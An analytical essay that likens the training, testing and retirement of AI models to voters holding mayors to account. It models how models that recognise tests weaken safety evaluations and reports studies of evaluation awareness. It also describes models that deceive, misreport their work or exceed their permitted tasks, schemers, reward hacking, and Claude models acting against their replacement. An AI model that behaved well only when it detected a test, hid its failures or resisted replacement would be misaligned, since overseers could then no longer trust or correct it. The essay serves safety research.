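A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's attempts at many tasks and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers call the score a reward, but the model receives nothing it could keep or spend. Each adjustment changes the model slightly, whereas a mayor re-elected because of his roads is the same person afterwards. Training is therefore neither sanctioning nor selection as voters practise them.

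Developers can also produce several versions of a model and keep the best. This is selection, and it works even if no version could have foreseen that developers would choose among them. Developers also select when they refuse to release a model that fails a test, but they then compare the model with a fixed standard instead of with other versions.

A developer may retire an AI model that is already in use for reasons unrelated to the model's conduct, although this is the step that most resembles voting out a mayor. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page for the company's customers, explains that Anthropic retires models to make room for new ones, and this applies even to models that behaved well.

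Each of these operations could also work as a sanction if the model foresaw it and valued continuing as it is. Researchers disagree about whether models want anything, but a threat can work as long as a model acts differently when its own future is at stake. Let $c$ be what the model gives up by behaving well, $V$ the value it places on continuing, and $\Delta$ the amount by which good behaviour raises its chance of continuing. The threat makes it behave if

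$$c < \Delta V.$$

Bad governors in Aruoba and colleagues' model make the same comparison. If an AI model places no value on continuing, $V$ is zero and the threat of replacement has no effect. If the developer will retire the AI model whatever it does, $\Delta$ is zero, and the AI model is like a mayor in his last term. An AI model that can tell when the developer is checking has something to gain from good behaviour only then, so the threat improves its conduct only in tests.

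Voters cannot change what a mayor wants, but a developer can try to change $c$ and $V$ through training. Training might produce a model that gives up nothing by behaving well, or one that does not mind being replaced. The threat of replacement would not influence a model that is indifferent to it, but that model would also have one less reason to cheat on tests.

### What a passed test proves

Call a model sound if it will behave well in use. Suppose that 90% of candidate models are sound, that sound ones always pass the developer's safety test, and that unsound ones pass with probability $q$. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model that passed is sound is

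$$\Pr(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1\,q}.$$

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidate models, 900 are sound and all of those pass the developer's test. If the 100 unsound models pass 95% of the time, 995 models pass and 90.5% of them are sound, so the developer has learned almost nothing. If they pass only 20% of the time, 920 models pass and 97.8% of them are sound.

In this example, only unsound models fail, so one failure proves that a model is unsound. Real tests also fail some sound models. If sound models fail 2% of the time, a model that fails the weaker test has only a 22% chance of being unsound, because 18 sound models fail along with 5 unsound ones. With the stronger test, the chance is 82%.

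A good test can become a poor one if models recognise it. Suppose an unsound model passes every test that it recognises as a test and 20% of the others. If it recognises half of all tests, it passes 60% of the time, and a pass raises the developer's confidence to 93.8%. If it recognises about 94%, it passes 95% of the time, and a pass raises confidence only to 90.5%.

Voters may gain when a bad mayor imitates a good one. But an AI model's good behaviour in a test helps its developer only as evidence of whether the model is good, and it isn't useful evidence if a bad model would behave the same way.

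### Models that recognise a test

Researchers have found that some models behave better when they identify a situation as a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that examines AI systems for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on a method of training models not to break rules secretly. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how the researchers gave two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, 26 kinds of test. They measured how often the models took covert actions, such as lying or sabotaging useful work, and how often the models' written reasoning mentioned that they might be under evaluation.

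| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions before the training | 13% | 8.7% |
| Covert actions after it | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentioned a test, before | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Reasoning that mentioned a test, after | 4.5% | 5.5% |

The training reduced covert actions by more than 95%, but it also made the models more likely to remark that they were being tested. A further experiment with o3 showed that reasoning about being tested itself reduces covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

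If the percentages for o3 cover the same attempts, its remarks about tests can't explain most of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions. Even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in every attempt where it mentioned a test, that would account for only 4.5 points. But a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The models in this study often misjudged what a test was for, and some misbehaved even when they had guessed correctly. Apollo Research did not think these models were capable of the most worrying kinds of deception.

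Test-awareness can also increase without safety training. In an experimental OpenAI training run meant only to make a model more capable, the share of attempts in which the model mentioned a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could also recognise tests of its alignment (how far it pursues the goals its developer intends) and often identify their exact purpose.

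Researchers can train a simple statistical tool, called a probe, on a model's internal activity to detect awareness of being tested that the model does not put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied probes to six models whose weights are public. Given one prompt from a test and one from ordinary use, the best probe for each model would identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal activity therefore reflects the difference to some extent, but this does not mean that they act on it.

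Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models act on their awareness of being tested. With each model, it publishes a system card, which describes the tests the model went through. For some tests, an investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a second AI model judges whether awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the second model judged this to be so in 43% of the test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier models.

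The 43% does not measure in how many transcripts the model behaved better than it would have in ordinary use. As cheema points out, the system card barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic's tests are closer to the 20% or the 95% version of the calculation.

Incidents outside a test's intended limits also count as evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic explained that recent incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low".

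### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work.

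The case shows that tests can still be useful when models can tell they are being tested. If models behave at least as well in tests as in use, a bad result, if anything, understates the problem, so OpenAI had good reason to take this result seriously.

OpenAI could also compare the new model directly with the one already in service, whereas voters can rarely compare a challenger with an incumbent this way. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. OpenAI rejected Astra and kept the model that had done better on those evaluations. The article calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

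The better of two models may still not be good. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A developer that always compares a new model with the last one can let its standard slip a little with each release.

The faults may have come with an improvement in persistence. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up when a task became difficult, which Jain called laziness, and that OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its limits. A developer that selects mainly for finished tasks may therefore get models that finish them without permission.

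Nothing suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra had behaved well in the hope of release, so the refusal to release it was not a sanction on the model. It may have been a sanction on the people who built the model, who lost a launch just before the company's developer conference. OpenAI's threat to reject a bad model was credible because it did not want to sell this one as it was.

A model that fails can still do harm if the developer keeps using it. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test inside OpenAI and involved no public release.

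The benefit of a test also depends on what the developer does with the models that fail. Out of 100 candidates, 90 of them sound, the stronger test would reject 8 of the 10 unsound ones. If the developer discards those 8, 97.8% of the remaining 92 are sound. Suppose it instead retrains the 8 until they pass, which cures half of them and only teaches the other half to pass. All 100 candidates then pass, but only 94% are sound. If retraining cured none of them, the share would be 90%, the same as with no test. Apollo Research makes the same point about any training against deception, which can either remove the deception or teach the model to hide it, with the same visible result.

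### Which motives training keeps

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe selection within a single model during training. "Cognitive patterns", their term for whatever in the model drives its choices, compete with one another. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of the two, restates the argument that training strengthens patterns that lead to high scores and weakens the rest. The patterns most likely to influence a model in use are therefore those whose actions during training did the most to preserve them.

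Three kinds of pattern fit this description. Fitness-seekers want to be kept, or want something close to it, such as a high score. Schemers have some other long-term goal and want to be kept because that would give them the power to pursue it. Kludges are bundles of narrower aims, such as pleasing the user, that happened to score well.

Three mayors might all keep the roads in repair, one because he loves winning elections, one because he wants another term so that he can give his cousin contracts, and one out of habit. Before the election, nobody could tell them apart by looking at the roads. This is called pooling. More of the same evidence would not help because, by Bayes' rule, a good result that all three are equally likely to produce does not change the odds between them.

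A schemer and a kludge may act very differently once the model is in use. A schemer might try to disable oversight, while a kludge would probably keep its habits even where they were no longer useful. The follow-up applies this distinction to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. Reward hacking driven by a general desire for high scores is more worrying than the same behaviour from a kludge, because a more capable model with that desire would look for new ways to satisfy it.

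Honest models can lose this competition if the scoring is faulty. Suppose a model can complete 80 of 100 tasks. It scores 80 if it admits the 20 failures, but 90 if it disguises them and the scorer misses half. Training then reinforces the habit of disguising failures. Good mayors who replaced the drain faced the same problem, because voters wanted to see new asphalt.

Some evidence fits the argument. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported that the reinforcement learning that developers use for their products makes models seek reward more. In October, it reported that GLM-5.3, a model with public weights, sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its later behaviour. A model must foresee such effects to behave well in training for the sake of what happens afterwards, but foreseeing them does not mean it is scheming.

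The main criticism is that the argument leaves too much out. Habryka objected that it ignores how a model's motives might change when it reflects on them, and the follow-up concedes that this might be the most important cause. The follow-up also predicts that motives will change during use, as models gain memory and communicate with one another, much as culture has shaped what people want. In that case, an AI model could be sound when it passed its test and unsound a year later. The models of elections exclude this possibility because they treat a politician's type as lasting.

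*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions the comparison with natural selection. Developers train a model on a vast amount of human writing before any reinforcement learning, so it has to understand ideas such as honesty and helpfulness very early. According to the essay, these ideas are then more likely to shape its motives too, although a model can understand honesty without caring about it. If this is right, good types could be common from the start, and the developer's problem would be to avoid training them into something else.

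Test scores alone cannot show which side is right. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns that training may improve a model's results on alignment tests without changing its underlying motives, and calls for new methods that could distinguish between competing explanations.

Developers can make it harder for a scheming model to know when to change its behaviour. A model that will never be trained again is like a mayor in his last term. If the developer may still retrain the model on what it does in deployment, the model can't know that it is in its last term. Ferejohn avoided a known last term in a similar way, by assuming that elections continue forever.

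### Retired models

The threat of replacement can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that in tests, some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement by a newer version and had no other recourse.

The inequality would predict this for a model that values continuing but cannot earn it. Anthropic retires models for capacity reasons however well they behave, so such a model can continue only by resisting. Voters face this problem less often, since a mayor in his last term usually has no way to stay in office.

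Anthropic has responded by reducing what a retired model loses. It promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of any it uses heavily in-house from now on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences about future models, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users who had come to value a particular model, and Anthropic provided both.

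Barro wanted politicians to have more to lose, and he considered a pension for last-term officeholders. Anthropic's promise resembles that pension but does not depend on good conduct, so it gives a model no reason to behave well. It may still remove a reason to behave badly, because it gives the model less to lose. Anthropic also wants to limit the loss to users and researchers, and to allow for the possibility that models have interests of their own.

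Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still use the model, and that the company gave it a place to publish weekly essays after it expressed interest in sharing its reflections. Anthropic warns that a model's answers in a retirement interview may depend on the setting and on how far it trusts the company, so the interviews are weak evidence of how much a model minds being retired.

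Anthropic kept Opus 3 available after retiring it, partly because so many users loved it. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o because users were attached to it too, although it was known for flattery. Deciding which models stay available by popularity would favor the models users like, whether or not they are sound.

### When earlier models help to build the next one

Voters who replace a bad mayor usually get someone the mayor did not choose or train. A new AI model, however, comes from the same company as the old one, and often from the same methods and data. The old model may have helped build the new one.

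Suppose that a new model is the same as its predecessor, sound or unsound, with probability $d$, and otherwise has a 90% chance of being sound regardless of its predecessor.

| Chance of inheritance, $d$ | New model sound if the old one was unsound | New model sound if the old one was sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 99% |

The more a new model inherits from its predecessor, the less a developer gains by replacing an unsound model. But if the predecessor has a good record, that record is also better evidence about the new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, cites experience with earlier models as a reason to think that the company's current ones have no severe hidden faults. This argument depends on how well Anthropic understands those earlier models, and the report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than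 the company believes.

Claude's part in building its successors is growing fast. Anthropic rates its research tasks by how much of the work AI does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did not work entirely alone in any measured area. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May.

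The share of AI R&D work that Claude reportedly leads at Anthropic, 26%, is not an estimate of $d$. People who build two models the same way can pass on a fault without any help from AI, and a model that leads a research task may find a fault in its predecessor. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI. No one appears to have measured how often faults pass from one model to the next.

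Inherited faults do more damage if earlier models also help to judge new ones. Suppose an unsound model normally passes a test 20% of the time, but passes 95% of the time when the model marking the test has the same fault. If the marking model has that fault half the time, the unsound model passes 57.5% of the time, and the developer's confidence that a model which passes is sound falls from 97.8% to 94%. Anthropic already uses an AI judge to score signs of test-awareness, and its risk report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment.

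People see only a small part of what these systems do. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. The monitoring system also flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

Outside evaluators can make the judgement more independent. From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to staff and unreleased results. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, which Anthropic's researchers were using mostly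 as an assistant.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about an early-warning threshold the company had set for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi raised a similar objection to Anthropic's judgement of its November model. A company that builds a model, tests it and decides whether it has passed is judging its own work, as a mayor would be if he inspected his own roads.

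But readers cannot fully check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster, in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

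### Evidence that voters never get

A developer can learn about a model in ways that voters can't learn about a politician. It can test thousands of identical copies on different tasks at once, so a model can have a longer record before deployment than a mayor has after a whole career.

If a model behaves well in all 10,000 of a varied set of tests, and ordinary use resembles the tests, the developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 3 in 10,000 uses. No one knows nearly as much about a mayor, but a model used a million times a day could still misbehave in up to 300 of those uses. All copies of a model also share the same faults, so a hundred towns that rely on one model are all served well or all served badly, whereas towns with different mayors will have some good ones and some bad ones.

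Repeating tests helps most if a model might recognise one test and miss the next. An unsound model passes the weak test 95% of the time. If each result is independent, a model that passes ten times has a 93.8% chance of being sound, and one that passes a hundred times has a 99.9% chance. But if 94% of unsound models recognise every test of this kind, a hundred passes leave the developer's confidence at about 90.5%, almost the same as after a single pass. A developer in this position needs different tests, preferably ones that look like ordinary work.

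Looking inside a model may help when its behaviour reveals nothing about its motives. Two mayors may repair the roads for different reasons, and voters can't read their minds. Probes can already detect some test-awareness in a model, and Anthropic uses such methods in its system cards. They are still unreliable, since a probe that picks the test out of a pair 70% of the time is wrong 30% of the time. Detecting test-awareness is also easier than finding out what the model would have done without it.

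A developer can repeat a test whenever it likes, without holding an election or leaving a town without a government. Delaying a launch may reduce its sales, but the test itself costs little. If the developer retrains the model after every failure, however, the model may learn to pass that particular test. The developer can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training or by letting someone else hold them. In July 2026, Apollo Research proposed that outside evaluators routinely test models during training.
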